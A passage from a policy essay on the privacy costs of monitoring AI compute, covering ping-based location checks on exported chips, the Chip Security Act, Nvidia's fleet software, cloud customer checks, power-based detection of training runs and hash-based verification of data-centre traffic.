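This protection is limited because the FAA does not control who receives the broadcasts. A police department or a company can set up receivers around a city and store every broadcast for as long as it likes, which would recreate much of the archive that the FAA gave up. An open signal can also endanger the pilot. In 2022, Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were locating Ukrainian drone operators with a receiver, made by the drone manufacturer DJI, that picks up a similar signal.

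In ordinary life, though, Remote ID reveals less than the other two systems, because a drone transmits only during a flight and spends most of its time in storage. A lobster boat reports its position all day, but this doesn't show where its owner goes after leaving the harbour. People drive their cars to the surgery, the church and the lawyer's office, and the same person is usually at the wheel. Even a few dozen sightings of a car are therefore revealing, although the plate identifies only the owner, who may have lent the car to someone else. A tracker on a machine that stays in one building, like those that some governments want for AI chips, would reveal far less about anyone's daily movements.

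## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it wants to know where exported chips are because smugglers keep evading the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it has to account for undetected smuggling.

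American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but manufacturers in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a smuggler can divert it at any of these sales. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Location verification*, checking that a device is where its owner or exporter says it is, would let officials look for a chip after the last sale they know about.

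### Timing a reply

The leading proposal is *ping-based location verification*, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It has three steps.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. Because the number was new, the chip can't have prepared the answer in advance.
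3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. If the reply arrives within a set limit, the chip passes.

The limit works because signals take time to travel. In fibre-optic cable they cover about 200 km per millisecond. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

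Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. (At the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound would be 1,500 km.) The chip is usually much closer than 1,000 km, since cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of the server. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but not the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi would need a limit of under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, because the Chinese border is less than 150 km from the city.

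A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can delay a reply even from a chip in the next street. The check can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but it can't show that a chip is in China. An alarm means only that the confirmation didn't arrive, and somebody then has to find out why.

These checks are far coarser than phone tracking. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position to within 20 metres about every two minutes, so a 1,000 km bound is 50,000 times less precise. The checks can also be infrequent. Moving a rack of servers to another country takes a while, so a check every week or two would probably be enough. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that delay-based checks are the most promising approach. They are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify,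 and they are precise enough for enforcing export controls.

The signature alone identifies a chip but not its owner. IAPS suggests combining the checks with a central chip registry. If the registry listed buyers, a single lookup would link a failed check on a chip to a company's name.

### Comparing the ways to check

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of whether location verification would help enforce the export rules. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner.

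The researchers reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timed pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

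To compare the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result depends on whether the scenarios cover real conditions, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have or where they keep them.

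Feldgoise cautions that pings have "serious limitations." Verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks it's impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. He doubts that any enforcement could stop smuggling completely and describes the aim as finding and breaking up the large rings. The study recommends letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, at least at first, and using physical inspections to supplement pings, especially for follow-up.

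The study was about cost and effectiveness, but its ranking also happens to favour privacy. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the staff, the other machines and perhaps customers' names on the racks. A ping reveals none of this. In Sacramento, by contrast, the cheap method covered thousands of households. An inspector may still visit after a failed ping, however, which reduces the privacy advantage.

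### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities already use a more precise method on some shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that the authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice.

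Putting trackers in high-risk shipments is essentially the technique from *Karo*, and it can lead investigators to whoever rents the warehouse or collects the boxes. Officials also have to decide which shipments are high-risk, and the buyer's identity and history presumably weigh heavily in that decision, so they choose which boxes to track based on what they already suspect about the people receiving them.

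A covert tracker reveals a good deal about a shipment, but only a few shipments carry one. Universal pings would be less intrusive for each buyer because they would reveal very little about each chip, but they would cover far more buyers. Owners abroad couldn't rely on *Karo* to challenge either method, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States.

### Nvidia's fleet software

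Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, now checks some of them itself. In December 2025 it announced optional software for data-centre operators to monitor power use, workload levels and faults across their chips. It said it would publish the code that runs on customers' machines. The software is now called Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips, so that the Commerce Department can audit them.

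A maintenance tool became part of export enforcement in about a year. This is function creep, though Nvidia announced the change openly and the new purpose is reasonable. The software's other readings matter more for privacy than the location does. A record of how heavily each chip is used shows when a customer starts a large job and how long it runs. That information is a trade secret for a big cloud company, and for a firm with four employees it is close to a record of when they work.

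Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

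In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and about his relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. When a chip goes missing, investigators soon start asking about people, because they can't learn from the chip how it happened.

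### What the Chip Security Act would let officials record

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things an export regulator might check: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. Checking the location is close to monitoring only the chip. The other two checks involve monitoring the user, although the user is normally a company rather than a person.

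The main American bill on location checks for exported AI chips is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 substitute | Concerns |
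|---|---|---|---|
| The check | Location verification on every covered chip before export, within 180 days | Within a year, some means of verifying that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern"; inspections or attestations can count | The chip |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | A chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user, or shows signs of tampering | A check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, or there are signs of tampering | First both, then mainly the chip |
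| The department's own record | May list each chip's location and current end-user | The same | Both |
| Who must supply information | Companies with an export licence | Also companies without one that help to make, sell or transfer the chips | Mostly the user |

Both texts allow, but don't require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's current user. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports the bill and acknowledges having no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. Such a treaty might be a good idea, but Rehman is proposing, before the record even exists, to collect names under an anti-smuggling law and keep them for another purpose.

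The most far-reaching part of the May 2025 text covered future requirements. It ordered Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functioning of illegally acquired chips. Commerce also had to look for mechanisms "to identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries", and for any that would serve a national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. If it found suitable mechanisms, it had to require them on exported chips.

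Workload verification would have turned a check on a machine into a check on its user's activities, and the reference to foreign policy set no limit on the purpose. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), removed workload verification and the methods for altering stolen chips. Huizenga's most recent revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, also omits both and drops the foreign policy clause.

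The clause about intermediaries survived both rewrites. An intermediary may be a shell company, but a person has to run it, and a broker who arranges shipments may work alone. This clause calls for monitoring people more plainly than any other part of the bill. That is probably unavoidable, because a smuggling investigation would achieve very little without identifying smugglers.

The June revision adds several protections. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It excludes chips inside the United States and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It also tells Commerce to work out how the rules can apply in countries with data privacy laws, which suggests that the drafters expect some of the information to be personal.

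The revision narrows what an exported chip itself has to reveal, but it also lets Commerce demand information for its record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing the chip. More people must therefore answer questions about the chip's user.

Few officials would be available to use the information. The Congressional Budget Office expected the March version of the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Ten people can't study every owner of an exported chip, but this limits surveillance only weakly, since software can search a well-organised register without them.

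The bill may become law very soon. Lawmakers have been negotiating over whether to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Beijing denounced in July (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the banking committee's chairman, agreed to the addition on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that this was the last approval the three bills needed and expected the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century. Until the negotiators publish their text, outsiders cannot be sure which version of the record and its duties they have chosen.

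### A licence to run a chip

Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, has a more ambitious plan. Under the plan, which he described to Reuters in May 2025, advanced chips would not start up unless they were licensed under the export rules.

This would be much more effective than a location check. A failed ping gives an overworked agency a lead, whereas a smuggler can't use a chip that won't start. The difference is like that between refusing to sell cold medicine and recording the sale.

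The danger of licensing each chip is that the issuer could single out one owner's machines. Buterin designed his weekly approvals to make that difficult. Because each licence has a holder, an official who wanted to silence a foreign newspaper could identify its servers and let their licences lapse. Foster could reduce the risk by issuing licences to whole classes of chip or by requiring a court order for a refusal. The June revision of the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to impose any such licensing.

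### Supporters, chip makers and China

Supporters say the pings reveal only a coarse location and that companies would hold the data. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. It also argues that verification would let American companies export more, because officials who can find a diverted chip have less reason to refuse a sale.

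The privacy argument is right about the timing measurement but leaves out the rest of the exchange. A server can normally see the internet address a reply came from, which often reveals the city and, with the internet provider's help, the customer. The data might not stay with companies either, because every version of the bill lets Commerce keep its own record of locations and users. Both gaps are easy to close. The server could report only whether it had confirmed the chip's region, then delete the timing measurement and the address. The June revision calls for Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it designs *enhanced* mechanisms, but it contains no rule on how long anyone may keep the readings from the first mechanisms.

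The chip industry has mainly complained that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's people told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) adds that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia itself now makes overseas customers verify where their chips are, so "infeasible" is hard to defend, although it is fairer to call the requirements untested at the scale of millions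 of chips.

China objects to American chips that report to anyone. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. China has an obvious interest in objecting, but a buyer in Malaysia or Germany could reasonably have the same worry, because the owner of a chip can't easily tell whether the software that answers a ping does anything else.

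A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in the design in 1994, few people bought the product, and the government gave up on it. Reber concluded that deliberately weakening hardware makes it less secure for everyone.

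Supporters reply that Clipper gave the government access to the content of private conversations, while a location check gives nobody a key to anything. The chip signs a random number and the server times the response. The supporters have the stronger argument, at least for a ping that does no more than that. The Clipper comparison fits Foster's licences better, since they would give an outsider control over the machine, and it would have fitted the workload checks in the 2025 text better still.

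### Chips in homes and small offices

Nearly everything reassuring about these checks depends on the chips being in data centres. A data centre's location doesn't reveal where a person worships, its machines run day and night regardless of any one person's routine, and its owner is generally a company with lawyers. None of this would hold if chips of the same class moved into desktop computers, as powerful hardware has tended to do after a few years.

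The distance measurement would still reveal little, such as that a dentist's computer is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The times of the replies would reveal more. A home computer replies only when it is switched on, so frequent pings would record when the owner starts work, goes to bed and leaves for a holiday. The warehouse door counter had the same problem. A home computer's internet address is also more sensitive than a data centre's, because it leads to a family rather than a business.

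The alarms would also become much less reliable, because a much smaller share of the machines would have been smuggled. Suppose the check covers 5 million chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 450,000 of them. If half of the diverted chips fail the check, and 1% of the others fail for innocent reasons, the check will produce 225,000 true alarms and 45,500 false ones. About five alarms in six would be correct, a far higher share than the Sacramento police could have expected. Now suppose the check covers 50 million machines in homes and offices, and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them. With the same error rates, it would produce 2,500 true alarms and about 500,000 false ones, so only one in 200 would be correct. The false alarm rate would probably be higher too, because people often unplug their computers or move house.

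| Imaginary case | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million chips in data centres, 450,000 diverted | 225,000 | 45,500 | 83% |
| 50 million machines in homes and offices, 5,000 diverted | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.5% |

Inspections after an alarm would also change. Inspecting a data centre interrupts a business that agreed to inspections when it bought the chips, but following up a failed check on a home computer means visiting someone's home, and 199 out of 200 of these visits would be for false alarms.

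American law might also treat a ping with a 1,000 km bound differently from a ping combined with a registered home address. The first resembles the beeper signal from the storage facility in *Karo*, where the monitoring was not a search. The second would tend to confirm that a certain machine was in a certain house, so it looks more like the signal from the house in Taos in the same case, where the monitoring was a search.

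For now, the June revision avoids the problem by excluding American machines and covering only chips designed or marketed for data centres. But the exclusion depends on how a company designs and sells a chip rather than what the chip can do. If an ordinary desktop computer ever becomes capable of running a dangerous AI system, lawmakers will have to choose between leaving it unchecked and extending the checks to people's homes. Weekly checks and immediate deletion would make the second choice less harmful, but they wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

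### When the chip is where it should be

A chip can also pass every location check while doing work that the export rules were meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. Its location would be the same whether it was running regional cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

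A location check that finds chips in the wrong country is useful even if it can't detect misuse in the right one, so the article goes too far in treating this limit as a reason not to bother with tracking. But the limit does explain why regulators face pressure to monitor the people using the chips as well as the chips themselves. Mollman notes that American lawmakers are already worried about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely. A customer in Shenzhen can rent computing power in Singapore without anybody moving a chip, and officials can't find that customer unless the cloud company checks who its customers are.

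## Cloud computing records: who rents the machines and what they run

A location check can't show who is renting a chip from abroad, so an official who wants to know has to ask the data centre for its customer records.

For years, American export law mostly did not restrict such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A foreign firm that could not get a licence to buy advanced chips could therefore usually rent thousands of them.

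### What a cloud company already knows

Cloud companies need a lot of information to send bills and keep their machines running. Lennart Heim and seven co-authors based a proposal on this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that records providers already largely hold can show what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it has used, without anyone opening the customer's files.

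Here are two invented customers of the same data centre.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment | A registered company, by bank transfer | A registered company, by card |
| Chips rented | 512, all at once | Between 20 and 90 |
| Duration | 61 days without a break | Three years so far |
| Power use | Near the maximum day and night | Rises in the morning, falls at night |
| Traffic between machines | Very heavy | Light |
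| Traffic with the outside | Little | Short exchanges with thousands of addresses |

Customer A is probably *training* a large AI model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Customer B is probably running a finished model to answer users' requests, which engineers call *inference*.

The bill also shows roughly how big A's job is. If *n* chips run for *t* seconds, each chip can perform *r* operations a second, and the job achieves a fraction *u* of that speed, the total amount of computing is

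$$C = n \times t \times r \times u$$

For Nvidia's H100 chip, *r* is about 10¹⁵, and 0.4 is a plausible value for *u*. A's 512 chips would then have performed about 10²⁴ operations in 61 days. The most demanding models take more than a hundred times as many.

Linking the records to a customer takes no work here, because the customer's name is on the bill. For A and B, that customer is a company, but a doctoral student who rents a single chip gets the same kind of bill, and it shows which nights she worked and when she stopped.

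### Telling training from ordinary use

Power use alone can reveal training because the chips repeat a regular cycle, about once a second, of calculating at full power and then pausing to exchange results. During inference, power use varies with the requests, which arrive at random. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) adds that a training run typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for several days to several months.

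Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick up this rhythm. The rhythm drifts because one overheated chip slows down all the others, so they borrowed a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone through noise. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, and it raised false alarms 1% of the time.

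Each of those tests lasted five minutes, so a day has room for 288 of them. At a 1% false alarm rate, a data centre that was only answering requests would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also tested a stricter rule that combines a whole day of readings and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of cases.

They then tried eight ways of hiding training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that no steady rhythm remained. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long rule still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed between 93% and 267% more computing to get an equally good result. All the power readings came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

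Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether measurements from a single chip's power cables could show what kind of work it was doing. They clamped a probe around the cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. They also disguised training in four ways, and the software detected at least 99% of it in three of them. The fourth disguise mixed small updates in with ordinary requests, and the software detected between 48% and 88% of that training, or at least 98% with an extra rule designed for it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

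A chip's own readings can also be used for monitoring. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved an average accuracy of 98.2% using readings taken once a second, but only about 43% against the hardest disguise. Whoever controls the software can forge these readings, which is a serious problem under a treaty, where the inspectors suspect the data centre's operator. Forgery is less of a concern when a cloud company is checking a customer, because the company can read its own meters.

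These are good results for such crude instruments, but the instruments detect training, which is normal and legal. A hospital teaching a model to read scans produces much the same pattern as a laboratory building something dangerous. Once training is detected, somebody still has to ask the customer what the model is for, just as a chemical seller has to ask what a sack of fertiliser is for.

Finer instruments would reveal more than this purpose requires. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have reconstructed users' text by observing which specialised parts of a model were active. A slow meter on a building's supply cable is very unlikely to allow that. Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe took ten million readings a second, but cutting the rate 256-fold made little difference to its accuracy, so an authority could require a much coarser instrument.

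### From customer checks to chip licences

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their largest customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. They wanted a threshold that would change over time so that it covered only the developers of the most advanced models. *Governing Through the Cloud* went further the next year, proposing four jobs for the companies: securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules.

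In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set the provisional threshold for such a model at 10²⁶ operations. A much broader requirement would have made the companies verify the identity of foreign customers, regardless of how much computing power they rented. Somebody in Lagos who rented a small server for a blog would have been covered. Every American customer would also have been affected, though less directly, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

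Neither the reports on AI training nor the identity checks were binding when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports, but the identity checks rested on an order from Trump's first term. By then the argument in Washington was mostly about Chinese companies.

Congress took that up with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026)). It would let BIS control remote use of American technology as it controls exports, if the use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill sets no threshold and names no countries or chips, leaving those decisions to BIS, as Freshfields' *Remote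 Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. At the end of July, the Senate had not yet voted on it. IAPS, the think tank behind the study of location checks, wants the Senate to broaden the bill's definition of cloud services, which it considers too narrow (IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*).

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). Banks must file similar reports about their customers.

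The Senate sponsors of the remote access bill had argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely (Office of Senator McCormick (2025)). BIS instead restricted the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping the hardware.

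The licence is still for a chip, but whether a chip needs one now depends on the customers of the data centre it is going to, and those customers can change after it arrives. The rule also covers a later change of use, and data centres already serving such companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including any direct or indirect owners in the listed countries (rule quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The indirect owner of a small company is often one person or a family.

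BIS had already moved in this direction in January, when it began considering applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case. The January rule's conditions included strict customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

### Dozens of firms or millions of people

The November rule measures computing power in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an account of an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold is about 760 of those chips. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach it.

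Biden's threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Under the same assumptions as for Customer A, reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s.

Dividing the number of chips for rent by the number a customer needs to reach a threshold gives the maximum number of customers that could be above it at any moment. The table uses an assumed total of 10 million H100s, or their equivalent, for rent from cloud companies.

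| Threshold | Chips needed | Most customers that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | About 310 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | About 13,000 |
| One typical server | 8 | 1.25 million |
| None | Part of one chip | No useful limit |

The true numbers for the first two rows must be far lower, because the calculation assumes that every chip goes to a customer exactly at the threshold, while in practice a few AI companies take an enormous share. The 10²⁶ threshold would probably cover a few dozen firms at most. The November threshold doesn't apply to customers from every country, but if it did, it might cover hundreds or a few thousand firms. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 chips costs about $1.1 million a month, so hardly any private individuals would do it.

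A high threshold therefore protects ordinary people well, and is probably the best protection available in this field. A pharmacy can't use a similar threshold, because someone buying ingredients for a drug laboratory buys the same small box as someone with a cold.

But this protection for small customers may not last. If the price of computing halved every two years, then after ten years the computing power of those 760 chips would cost about $34,000 a month, which many small businesses could afford. Regulators could raise Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold to keep exempting them. But developers are also learning to build equally capable models with less computing, and a regulator worried about what the models can do will want to lower the threshold. If small customers can build dangerous models, a threshold low enough to cover those models will also cover small customers.

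A determined customer can also stay below any threshold by splitting a job across accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises inspectors to assume that jobs from many different cloud customers may all belong to one actor, who could run the pieces side by side or one after another. People get around purchase limits on cold medicine in a similar way, by sending friends to buy more. Splitting a training job is slower and more awkward, so fewer people could manage it. But to catch those who do, cloud companies would have to compare their small customers with one another, and probably with their competitors' customers.

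The November rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres to deal with splitting across buildings. It is less clear whether it also adds up power across customers. Wiley describes the threshold as power provided to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster writes of companies in the plural. If the total across customers counts, the threshold would still limit who needs a licence, but a data centre would have to find out where every customer's parent company is based, even for customers renting a single chip.

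### Checking who uses a model

Most people who use AI never rent chips. They type questions into a model someone else trained, and the companies that run these models have begun to check users' identities too.

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to build products on some of its advanced models. It said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work that its safeguards might otherwise block. It has also described plans to give vetted institutions access to less restricted models for biology.

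OpenAI has a good reason for the cyber scheme. An engineer who has to repair a piece of software and an attacker who plans to break into it can ask for help finding its weaknesses in identical words. A company that can't tell them apart must either refuse the engineer or help the attacker. Knowing who is asking lets it answer more of the legitimate requests.

Civil-liberties groups have made their objections mainly in the related debate about online age checks. EFF, which brought the Sacramento case, argues that identity checks end anonymous reading and speech, shut out people without the right documents, and create collections of identity documents that thieves can steal. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its contractors. The loss of anonymity may be worse with chatbots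 than with most websites, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A check that applies only to advanced security work affects few of these people, which is a strong argument for keeping it that narrow.

The companies also monitor accounts whose owners they have never verified, and what they find can force them to decide whether to report a person to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for messages about violence, and the company closed the account. Its staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later disclosed that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

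OpenAI later loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. Eight deaths make it hard to argue for waiting, but the reviewers in June 2025 could not know which of the alarming accounts belonged to a future killer. A looser rule will send the police to more people who were writing a thriller or having a terrible week. If a service wrongly reported one in 100,000 of its 500 million users, the police would receive 5,000 reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. The second account also gives companies a reason to demand identity documents from all users, since closing an account does little if its owner can open another.

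### Proof without the data

Some engineers hope to avoid much of this by proving what a data centre has run without showing anyone the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so with *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data.

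Their scheme works in four steps.

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate hashes of everything that goes in or out.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes and the times, but not the data. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and challenge the operator to produce the matching data.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared job and check that it gives the recorded output. The inspectors learn the result without reading the data.

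The same devices remove features of the traffic that an operator could use to hide a message, such as the exact timing of each packet. The proposal does not rely on any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the operator check that the inspectors receive only hashes. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

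The scheme has acknowledged limits. The recording devices don't stop a secret job from running, although they should make it very hard to get the results out through the monitored cables. Rerunning a job exactly is difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs each time. Somebody also has to decide whether a declared job was allowed. The scheme doesn't find computers that the operator never declared, and ruling out a hidden transmitter in the building requires separate physical monitoring.

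It also can't replace the checks that the November rule requires. Hashes could help prove that a job was inference rather than training, but they can't show where a customer's parent company is based.

For ordinary users, the biggest problem is storage. The operator has to keep the full content of the traffic for as long as the inspectors may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues designed the scheme around data centres that answer outside customers' requests, so this content would include people's questions and the model's answers. The inspectors would never read most of it, but others might want to. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing the company, wanted them as evidence. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring inspectors to choose their samples within a few days, after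 which the operator could delete the rest.

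## Is the distinction stable? The cases compared

Under the hash scheme, the data centre would store everything, but inspectors would read almost none of it. Most systems described as artifact sensing have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses.

| System | What it reads | Link to a person | Who chooses where to look | What the operator keeps | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
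| Radiation detectors at a border | Gamma rays | The traveller is present | Nobody, since everyone passes | Records of alarms | Questions, sometimes a search |
| FBI radiation vans | Gamma rays | The address | The FBI, from a list | Not public | Not public |
| City sewage | Virus genes | More sampling up the pipes | Whoever runs the programme | Genetic data, mostly without human DNA | A warning to hospitals |
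| Dormitory sewage | Virus genes | The list of residents | The university | Results for each building | Tests for the residents |
| Sacramento electricity meters | Hourly use | The customer's account | Police, by zip code | Hourly readings | A letter or an investigation |
| EINSTEIN's malware signatures | Known patterns in traffic | A network address | Covers all agency traffic | Matches | An alert or a block |
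| EINSTEIN's flow records | Addresses, times and volumes | Login records | Covers all agency traffic | Everything, for up to three years | An analyst's inquiry |
| EU rules on explosives precursors | The order and the buyer's behaviour | Proof of identity | The seller | Sales records, for 18 months | A report to the authorities |
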